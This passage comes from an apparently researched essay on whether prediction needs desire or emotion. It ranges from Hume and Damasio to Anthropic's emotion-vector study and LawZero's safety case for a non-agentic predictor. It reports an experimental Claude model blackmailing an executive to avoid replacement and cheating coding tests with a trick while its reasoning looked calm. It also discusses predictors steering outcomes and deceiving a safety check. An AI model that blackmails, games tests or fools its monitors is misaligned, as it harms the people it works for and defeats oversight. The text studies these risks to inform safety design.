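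A system with only beliefs would deal with every mismatch between itself and the world by changing itself. If flood software expects the river to stand at 3.0 metres and the gauge reads 3.4, the software revises its estimate rather than opening a spillway to bring the river down. If a predictor instead picks whichever forecast will score best, and ruins a bank because a ruined bank is easier to predict, it is changing the world to suit its score. Part of that system has the direction of fit of a desire, even though its engineers call its outputs predictions.

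The distinction between beliefs and desires is less sharp in practice than in the example. Some people keep a belief despite plain evidence against it, and some desires fade as soon as people see that they won't be satisfied. An engineer could still use the distinction as a rough guide when searching a network for something like a desire, which would survive contrary evidence and change the network's outputs in ways that tend to make the world match it.

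Smith has revised much of his moral theory since then, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he still explains actions by a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. He applies this even to thinking. Someone who asks what can be known by reflection alone is curious to find out, and believes that attending to the question will satisfy that desire.

This point is about the act of inquiring, so it doesn't show that reasoning about what is true needs desire. A hydrologist needs some motive to get up and read the gauges, such as curiosity or a salary, but flood software can run at six every morning because an engineer scheduled it. Something has to determine which question gets answered, and with a machine, the person asking can do that.

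### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Several philosophers reject Hume's view. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that a person who recognises that something will hurt her tomorrow can be moved to prevent it today, without any separate desire about her future. Nagel allows that she wants to avoid the pain, but he thinks this desire follows from her seeing the reason and doesn't explain why she acts. John McDowell argued that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation is enough on its own to move her. On his view, someone who fully appreciates that a guest is embarrassed will change the subject, and anyone who stays unmoved doesn't see the situation quite as she does.

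Humeans point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, while only one of them gives. Their opponents reply that the two must differ in some other belief, or that the one who doesn't give has a competing motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an example from Russ Shafer-Landau, in which a woman wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds that nothing there interests her, and leaves after a summer of carpentry. Since she had no desire to be a lawyer, her belief that she had one seems to have motivated her. A Humean can answer that she did want to study law until she learned what it was like, or that she wanted to please her parents.

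Smith considered it incoherent for one state to have both directions of fit, because the same evidence would have to make it both disappear and persist. Bromwich answers that the two directions can apply to different things. Suppose the dam operator believes that flooding the village would be wrong. A decisive argument to the contrary would make her give up the belief. While she holds it, it disposes her to keep the spillway shut, not to make flooding wrong. Smith thought such motivating beliefs implausible even if coherent, because depressed people seem to keep their moral views while losing their motivation. Bromwich replies that depression also distorts how people think, so these cases don't show that the beliefs survived intact.

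Bromwich goes further than most of Hume's critics and argues that every belief can motivate. She imagines a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, although she has no wish to mislead anyone. She draws no conclusions from the supposed belief and isn't surprised to read the opposite. It is hard to see how she believes it. On this view, believing something includes being disposed to answer, infer and act as though it were true.

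Bromwich notes that a belief disposes its holder to act as if it is true, not to make it true. This view is compatible with a harmless predictor, as long as the predictor's beliefs are about rivers. If the software believed that the town would flood, it would be disposed to say so when asked, as an oracle should.

Moral beliefs are harder to reconcile with a system that has no preferences. If Nagel and McDowell are right, a predictor that came to believe it ought to save the village might have a motive to do so, and would then no longer be indifferent to outcomes. A false moral belief might motivate it just as strongly. But a predictor can know a lot about morality without holding such a belief. To forecast a protest, it has to estimate how many residents would call a levee breach wrong, which is a belief about the residents. McDowell's view is also somewhat reassuring because it holds that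 people are motivated by a whole outlook on how to live, and a predictor could store a list of true sentences without having such an outlook.

Nobody has settled the dispute. The Stanford entry says it isn't even clear whether the question is about concepts or about how minds work. A safety argument that depended entirely on Hume being right would therefore be fragile.

### Intelligence without any particular goal

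Nick Bostrom tried to avoid that dependence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent seeks for its own sake. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

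If beliefs can't motivate, then no amount of learning will make the machine stop counting. Bostrom gave three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. High intelligence might not require those beliefs. Or someone might build an intelligent system so unlike a human mind that it contains nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

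The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. He left out any richer kind of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

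He also allowed exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't imply that it is easy to give a machine the goal one wants.

Orthogonality counts against a common argument that an intelligent system must have goals, which is that intelligence brings drives such as ambition or a fear of death. If a capable system could just as well want to count sand, those drives don't come from its intelligence. But orthogonality is about which goals an agent can have, so it doesn't establish that an intelligent system could have none.

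The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a biological version of this argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance without giving it the urge to do so. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates who could use cleverness to gain social rank. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet they live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun thought that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

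Zador and LeCun's argument is convincing about urges, but an agent can seek power or resist a shutdown without having an urge to do either. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" here because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He observed that most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, and they do it because not doing it would cause trouble for their other plans. Staying switched on can be an instrumental goal in the same way, even for a machine with no fear of death. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", and this worry applies to systems with goals. Their argument is more reassuring about a predictor that has no goals.

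### What Elliot kept and what he lost

The human evidence comes mainly from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost tissue there when surgeons removed a tumour.

According to an article in Silicon Canals, Elliot had been an accountant. After the operation he scored in the superior range on the cognitive tests Damasio's team gave him, and he could reason about ethics, foresee consequences, and describe in detail what a sensible person would do. But he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to file one document. He lost his job and went into business with people almost anyone else would have turned down within minutes.

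Damasio noticed that Elliot described his own ruin without distress. In one test Elliot listed many reasonable ways to handle an awkward social situation, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio thought Elliot's options no longer felt better or worse than one another, so he had no basis for choosing.

Elliot had therefore kept most of the abilities a predictor needs. He could describe the probable results of a choice, but he couldn't reliably use that knowledge to choose. If his case is typical, this kind of emotional loss mainly damages reasoning about what to do.

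Elliot is only one patient, and his injury came after about thirty years of normal emotional life, during which he had learned how people behave. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Their general intelligence was normal, but unlike patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. Emotion may help children acquire knowledge that adults can then keep without it. A language model learns about people very differently, by reading what they have written, so it is unclear how far this applies to machines.

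### Four decks of cards

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, that reproduces the patients' trouble in a laboratory. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it, players start with $2,000 and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card wins some money, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ.

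| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings per card | $100 | $50 |
| Winnings over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose the whole $2,000 after 80 cards, while someone who drew only from C and D would finish with $4,500. Healthy players usually try all the decks, prefer A and B at first, and then move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep returning to A and B, even as their money runs out.

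Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, studied whether emotion guides players before they understand the game. They measured tiny changes in how much ten healthy people and six patients sweated as they played. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten cards, to ask the players what they thought was going on.

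The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to reach for one, before they could say that anything was wrong with those decks. Most had a hunch by about the fiftieth card. By about the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. None of the patients showed this increase in sweating. Three of the six eventually identified the bad decks correctly but kept choosing them.

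Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that without these biases knowledge may not be enough. Their conclusion fits Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* that the body reacts to an option's likely result, and the brain uses its sense of that reaction to mark the option as good or bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that the healthy players had chosen well before they knew what they were doing. Bechara and colleagues had asked open questions, which players may answer vaguely even when they know a lot. Maia and McClelland's questionnaire, as *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and how many losses to expect over ten cards.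 The answers showed that players knew early in the game which decks were better, and that they reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

This seriously weakens the evidence that bodily reactions come before knowledge in healthy people. It doesn't explain why the three patients who could name the bad decks still chose them, though three is a small sample.

The patients' behaviour may have a cause other than missing feelings. The original decks are arranged so that A and B look best at first, and the patients may have trouble abandoning that first impression. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by reordering the cards so that the penalties in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

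*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects the bodily part of Damasio's hypothesis altogether and treats it as a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century theory of emotion. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders argue that none of the criticism refutes the hypothesis, that other kinds of data also support it, and that critics wrongly assume that bodily signals must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

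Emotion can also make decisions worse. Suppose someone offers you twenty bets, each with an even chance of losing $1 or winning $1.50. Each bet is worth 25 cents on average, so a player who wants money should take them all, but many healthy people refuse some after a loss. When researchers offered bets like these to patients whose injuries had blunted their emotions, the patients took more of them and earned more.

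A very short program could do well at the Iowa task by sampling each deck, keeping a running average of the results, and drawing from the deck with the highest average. After enough cards to reveal the penalties, it would settle on C or D without feelings or any equivalent of sweating palms. But the programmer would still have to give it a goal by telling it to prefer higher averages. Without that instruction, the program would have no reason to draw from one deck rather than another.

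### Too many goals and too little time

In 1967, Herbert Simon gave a different reason why an intelligent system might need something like emotion. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had argued that computer programs differ from people partly because human thinking always involves emotions and several motives at once. Simon accepted that a good theory of thinking had to explain this, and tried to show that a machine could think this way too.

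Simon's argument starts from a mind that can do only one thing, or a few things, at a time. If it has many goals, it needs to know when to stop working on one of them. Simon suggested that it could stop after getting a good enough result, using up a set amount of time, or failing enough times. It also needs a way to drop its current task when something urgent happens. The interruption might come from a sudden noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a worrying memory. He proposed that in people, emotion interrupts the current task.

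Suppose the river town's software works through twelve half-hour jobs in a fixed order and checks the upstream gauges only once per cycle. If a dam bursts just after the check, the software could take about six hours to detect it. An engineer can fix this with one line of code that suspends every other job whenever a gauge rises 20 centimetres in ten minutes. This rule serves some of the functions that fear serves in a person.

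Elliot seems to have spent the afternoon on the document because he couldn't stop deliberating. He could keep finding considerations for and against each way of filing it, and he had no sense that the difference wasn't worth an afternoon. A program can have a similar fault, which a simple rule can fix, such as stopping once another minute of work is unlikely to improve the result by more than a set amount.

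Simon's argument is persuasive for any system with limited time, including one that only works out what is true. It applies less to an oracle than to a person, because people have many goals that compete for attention, while an oracle may receive one question at a time. The oracle still has to decide how to spend its computing time on that question, but this doesn't require a preference for a dry town, just as choosing whether to rerun a rainfall model or a snow model doesn't. The engineer who wrote the gauge rule had that preference, but the software can follow the rule without it.

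### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A language model can acquire something that resembles emotion from text, so designers may not need to add it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. They compared each emotion's stories with the rest to find the pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

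A vector of this kind can be used to measure how active the pattern is at any point in a text. In one check, the prompts differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, a user claimed to have taken. As the claimed dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern just before the model replied became more active and the "calm" pattern less active. Since only a number had changed, the model was responding to the danger and not just to emotional words.

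Researchers can also *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern while it works. They used this to test whether the patterns affect what the model prefers. They offered the model pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as being trusted with something important to someone, or helping defraud elderly people of their savings. The model tended to choose activities that activated the patterns for pleasant emotions. Strengthening a pattern while the model read about an activity also changed how much it preferred that activity. Across the steered emotions, the size of this effect correlated strongly (0.85 out of a maximum of 1) with how well the emotion had tracked the model's preferences before steering.

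In one experiment, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with another AI system and that he was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised this rate to 72 percent, while steering it in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 0. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

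Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but at high levels of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail.

The researchers found similar effects when they gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct method could. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the trick had worked. The model cheated in this way more often when steered toward desperation and less often when steered toward calm. In some of the runs steered toward desperation, its written reasoning was composed and methodical, so someone who read only the text would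 have missed the cause.

Anthropic calls these patterns *functional emotions*, meaning internal representations of emotion concepts that shape the model's behaviour much as emotions would shape a person's. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

The patterns come largely from the model's initial training in predicting text. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger will predict both letters better. Later training made some patterns, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", more readily active and others, such as "enthusiastic", less so. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by neuroscientists at Stanford's Luo Lab, notes that when a text has several characters with different emotions, the model represents each character's emotions separately. Anthropic also found that the patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next words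 and don't keep a lasting record of the model's own mood.

A model trained only to predict would therefore probably contain something very like the "desperate" pattern and use it to predict what a desperate person does next, without preferring any outcome for that person. The pattern becomes dangerous when the model is predicting the behaviour of an assistant that can send emails, because imitating an agent can reproduce the agent's goals.

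This also weakens part of Zador and LeCun's reassurance. Language models did not go through natural selection, but they are trained on text by people who did, and that text includes a great deal about fear of death and what it drives people to do. A model can learn how someone acts to stay alive without having evolved a survival instinct.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that "functional emotion" is the right name. Fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and changes what they remember, and these effects last throughout the episode. The Anthropic study mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, and Goldenberg and Gross see no sign of such changes in it. They also argue that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a single consistent pattern for fear looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear itself. They would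 accept that a machine has emotion, even without a body or conscious feeling, if its processing changed in these lasting ways.

They are right that the study doesn't demonstrate this. It doesn't rule it out either, because a language model weights parts of a text differently depending on the content, and steering toward desperation might change those weights. If strengthening one internal pattern can more than triple the rate of blackmail, developers have reason to monitor it, whatever psychologists call it.

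### Concern for others

The evidence supports two of the three supposed needs. Deciding what to do requires an end, which someone else can supply, and a reasoner with limited time needs some way to direct its attention. Neither the patients' behaviour nor the experiments on Claude show that either of these requires feeling. Working out what is true requires even less, because whoever asks the question has already provided the end. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to think that a predictor must acquire emotional drives as it becomes more capable, although one trained on human writing will probably learn to represent them.

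A predictor without emotion would also lack compassion. Hume's list of calm passions includes benevolence and kindness to children, along with resentment and the love of life. On his theory, someone with no passions would wish neither to harm nor to spare the village below the levee. So an oracle that knows a plan will flood the village may not volunteer a warning.

The lack of concern matters more in a system that still has a goal. In the Anthropic study, the "angry" pattern became active when a user wanted help exploiting young, poorer customers who tended to overspend, and the "loving" pattern became active when a user was sad. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more likely, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. A developer who removed everything resembling emotion from an agent but left its goal might therefore remove restraint and sympathy along with desperation,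 which could make the agent more dangerous than before.

A predictor with no goal doesn't need to be restrained from pursuing one, but someone still has to care about the people its answers affect. It gives a 98 percent chance that a village will flood the same way it gives a 98 percent chance of rain, and whoever reads the forecast is responsible for getting the villagers out.

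## Designing a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a predictor that prefers no outcome. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical case for its safety. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers. It resembles a theoretical scientist who explains existing data and plans no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit those data equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right.

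LawZero's method is to rewrite the training data, train the predictor toward a fixed target, keep the effects of its answers out of training, and check each answer before releasing it. A drug company's claim that "this drug is safe" can illustrate each step.

### Turning a claim into a fact about who made it

A model that learns to continue people's text picks up their errors and purposes. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite every source before training, a step it calls *contextualization*. For example, "This drug is safe" becomes "The manufacturer's press release of 3 March said that this drug is safe," which is true even if the drug is unsafe.

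In the rewritten data, direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements appear as facts. Nearly everything else appears as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. If a drug trial found serious liver damage in four of 2,000 patients, that count could appear as a fact if it were verified, but the researchers' conclusion that the drug is safe would appear as something they said.

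This also works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!" or "Red is the best color". The design handles contested moral claims the same way, so it doesn't require settling whether moral truths exist. But its accuracy guarantee covers only claims with a definite truth value.

The rewriting makes repetition much less of a problem. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who make those claims.

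Sorting the records correctly is hard, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. A press release mislabeled as a fact would badly mislead the predictor. The researchers reduce this risk by treating a record as a communication act unless there is good reason not to.

### Estimating whether the claim is true

The data now record what the company said but not whether the drug is safe. The predictor has to infer whether it is safe, and the target for its answer is the posterior probability.

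A drug is "safe" here if it causes serious liver damage in fewer than one patient in 1,000, and the prior probability that this drug is safe is 0.5. The company would call a safe drug safe with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one safe with probability 0.80. Its press release calling the drug safe raises the probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40), or 0.54. If a thousand websites copy the press release without checking it, the probability stays at 0.54, because they would have copied it whether or not the drug was safe. If the trial's four cases in 2,000 patients are eight times as likely with an unsafe drug as with a safe one, the probability falls to 0.13.

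A second component, the generator, proposes explanations to the network that approximates the posterior. For the press release, it might propose that the company withheld an unfavourable trial. Suppose the predictor assigns this explanation a probability of 0.4, and the drug a 0.02 chance of being safe if the explanation is true and 0.20 if it is false. The weighted average is then 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20, or about 0.13. Training penalises inconsistencies, such as a direct estimate of the drug's chance of being safe that differs from this average.

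Whenever the generator explains a claim, it must include the possibility that the claim is true. Without this rule, the predictor would get little training in judging facts, because direct measurements make up a small share of the data.

Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, since the predictor evaluates whatever the generator proposes. They compare the predictor to a reliable checker, who can use a proof from someone untrustworthy. The comparison works better for bad arguments than for missing ones, because the predictor may not take withheld trials into account if the generator never mentions them.

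A user can then write the statement "this drug is safe" in the format reserved for facts and get back a probability, such as 0.13. This number is meant to be the system's own estimate, not an imitation of what a doctor or a company spokesman would say. LawZero never trains the predictor to play a conversational role.

### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. If doctors stop prescribing the drug after seeing the 0.13, and the manufacturer complains, the complaint must not influence training. Developers also can't keep whichever version attracts the fewest complaints, or even the one whose forecasts prove most accurate after release, because selecting for that accuracy could reward forecasts that make themselves come true. Records of what happens after release may be included in a larger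 dataset for a later training run, but only if they are treated like any other records.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid using the results of deployment to select future predictors. This rule constrains the whole organisation. A company that redesigned its predictor because customers disliked the forecasts would arguably break it, even if its training code contained no reference to customers.

The predictor still has to model its own influence. During training, it answers questions such as "If the system announced 0.13, how many people would take this drug next year?" The announcement may change next year's sales, but it must not change the predictor's estimate of what the trial found. The question specifies the announcement, so the predictor does not choose it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

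Sometimes several announcements would each be correct once people had reacted. Ordinary code then chooses among them by a rule that people have audited, such as preferring the less harmful one. (Heitzig's alternative is to announce a set of probabilities.)

Bengio and colleagues also define neutrality formally, in terms of swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in every coin toss after today. Training is neutral if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike.

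In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the predictor announces any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for a step to the right, that probability becomes correct. To steer the number to 10, a predictor could announce 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. A neutral predictor can't do this because if it pushes the number to the right at 5, it must push equally hard to the left at −5, and steering toward 10 requires pushing to the right in both places.

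However, a neutral predictor could steer the number toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering. How much it excludes in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than the network it produces, because any real network will make some lopsided errors.

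### Deciding whether to release an answer

The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a listed harm too much. It measures this increase in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm.

Suppose the listed harm is serious liver damage from the drug in at least 1,000 people, whether accidental or deliberate. Its probability is 0.010 if the system gives no answer. Answering that the drug is probably unsafe would lower this to 0.006, so the scaffold releases the answer. Another user asks how likely a certain dose is to cause liver damage that routine blood tests would miss. Answering would raise the probability to 0.015, an increase of 0.41 in log-odds. This exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

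A fixed threshold in log-odds can pass an answer that raises the probability of harm more than one it withholds. An answer that raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.54 would add only 0.16 to the log-odds and pass, although it adds four percentage points and the withheld answer would have added half a point. Designers who care about the expected number of victims may want a second limit.

Small increases can also accumulate. If ten answers each add 0.1, and the effects simply add up, the probability of harm rises from 1 percent to about 2.7 percent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment but do not specify how to divide it among individual answers.

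### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Fornasiere and colleagues begin by noting that a network has no coherent goals at the start of training, when its settings are random, and that the posterior it is supposed to approach has none either. The danger is that the network might acquire a goal during training.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the scaffold's check would raise the log-odds of the listed harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. They argue in three steps that such predictors are unlikely.

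First, they consider only harms that are hard to cause by accident. A predictor that wanted many people to keep taking a harmful drug would have to mislead patients, doctors and regulators for months. It would also have to tell the scaffold each time that its answers were harmless. These false answers would have to support one another, or someone would notice.

Second, very few predictors give false answers in such a coordinated pattern. Bengio illustrated this with the board game Go in his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper has a larger example with 100 critical answers for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes each particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that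 make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Finally, training has no reason to seek out these rare predictors, because it never learns which ones would cause harm.

The second step is the most doubtful, because a network's errors often share a cause. Suppose one network in a million contains an internal rule that lowers every estimate of liver damage. That rule can produce all 10,000 errors, so the fraction of dangerous networks could be as high as one in a million, far more than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that their number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the theorem doesn't provide a better number.

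### The bound

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

- *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks still have random settings.
- *C_bad* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, at any stage and in any band.

Their theorem says that, at every stage of training,

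probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To illustrate the proof with invented numbers, suppose one predictor in a billion is dangerous in band A and one in five billion in band B, and training multiplies these fractions by at most 1,000. After training, at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in A and one in five million in B. If 30 percent of trained predictors end up in A and the rest in B, the overall probability is at most 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.7 × 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.44 in a million. The theorem applies the worst band's limit to every band, which gives the simpler limit of one in a million.

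| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 | One in a billion |
| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 1, which guarantees nothing |

Training routinely makes some kinds of network far more than a billion times as likely as they would be under random settings. For example, a network with random settings would almost never forecast the weather well, but training reliably produces networks that do. Comparing predictors within a band removes this effect, since all predictors in a band are about equally accurate. C_bad therefore measures only how much training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones that fit the posterior equally well. It could be large if the training algorithm found planners more easily than other accurate networks and those planners tended to be dangerous.

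Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's algebra is simple. They support the claim that R_shell is small with a geometric argument, which treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are a million questions, 100 of them matter for some harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 questions account on average for one ten-thousandth of the squared error. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 1% or more is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

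But a real network's arrow doesn't point in a random direction. Bengio and colleagues note that the advantage can disappear if the easiest errors for a network to make are also the harmful ones. Their more detailed bound accounts for this. To calculate it, they add three terms that increase the risk, subtract a term for rarity, and raise e to the result. The three terms reflect the number of harmful patterns, the bias in the starting networks, and how well the signals available to training happen to identify dangerous predictors. If these terms are 20, 5 and 15, and the rarity term is 100, the bound is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If the rarity term is only 30, the bound is e¹⁰, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

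Nobody can calculate these terms for a real system yet. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

### What LawZero has proved and what it has built

The safety case combines proofs, informal arguments and plans.

| Part of the case | Status |
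|---|---|
| The bound follows from its conditions | Proved |
| The exact posterior is neutral between interchangeable futures | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare among equally accurate ones | Argued informally |
| Training doesn't greatly favour them | Argued informally |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the scaffold's check | Assumed |
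| A program that rewrites the sources | Requirements only |
| A complete Scientist AI | Planned |

Readers who reject the claims about rarity can still rely on a simpler result. If the network approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the posterior is safe with the check in place, then the network eventually becomes safe too. This result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or rule out a dangerous stage earlier in training. The main theorem is meant to cover those earlier stages.

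LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim is reasonable for hidden goals, because a predictor closer to the posterior has less room for coordinated lies, but it is too strong for safety in general, because a more accurate predictor is also more useful to a poisoner. The release also describes the argument as resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

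Experimental work lags behind the theory. According to the release, LawZero was proposing experiments to test the assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The full design requires a network trained from scratch on contextualized data. An easier first test would be to retrain an existing language model toward the same target and see whether it became more honest or reasoned more accurately.

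### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues leave several dangers outside their guarantee:

- **Misuse.** A person can use an honest answer to cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version accept only factual questions and refuse questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. That would also rule out many harmless uses, such as asking whether a dam operator is likely to open a spillway.
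- **Honest mistakes.** The predictor may lack data or computing power. A single false "safe" could injure thousands of patients without any hidden goal.
- **Hostile queries.** Someone may design a question or document to mislead the system. Contextualization should help, because the predictor would read "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote and not as an order. An attacker might still corrupt the program that does the rewriting.
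- **Agents built on the predictor.** The theorem doesn't cover a program that uses the predictor's answers to choose actions.
- **Several predictors interacting.** The theorem covers one predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee survives when many influence one another.

They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results.

Even for the dangers it covers, the theorem defines safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. Suppose the drug causes cancer after twenty years, and the data contain no sign of this. The posterior may then give cancer a very low probability. A network that reproduced this probability would count as safe even though the patients would get cancer, because the definition of danger uses the posterior's estimate of harm.

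The same limitation matters for the earlier argument that beings in a simulated universe might influence an ideal predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing a malicious agent would also predict the harm that agent does, which would make the scaffold more cautious. This is a good answer if the agent is part of the world that the posterior describes, but it is less convincing if the agent writes the predictions, because the agent could then report a low estimate of harm.

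### Does neutrality make the predictor less accurate?

Critics of LawZero's earlier proposals objected that a predictor that ignores its own influence will be wrong about a world where people read its answers. The 2026 design largely meets this objection by modeling each announcement as an event with effects. However, this requires answering hypothetical questions about announcements, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

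Another objection is that a system must act to learn what causes what, but it can also learn from experiments that others have carried out. Observation alone won't always show whether people who take a drug are healthier because of it or because healthy people are more likely to take it. A randomised trial is just as informative to someone who only reads the results. Bengio and colleagues would include other people's experiments in the predictor's data, and would also let ordinary code run searches and simulations and pass it the results. But if nobody has done the right experiment, the predictor can only report its uncertainty. A system that chooses its own experiments would probably learn faster, as Gwern argued about agents in general.

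Rewriting the data might also lose information that ordinary language models use. Bengio and colleagues answer that the contextualized data contain everything in the original text, along with its source. A predictor could recover the next word of a text by estimating the probability of each possible continuation. But a network might still learn this information less efficiently than it would from the original text.

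### Knowledge that the system cannot put into words

A system may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting it to report that information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. This problem is difficult because people can train a system only on questions whose answers they can check.

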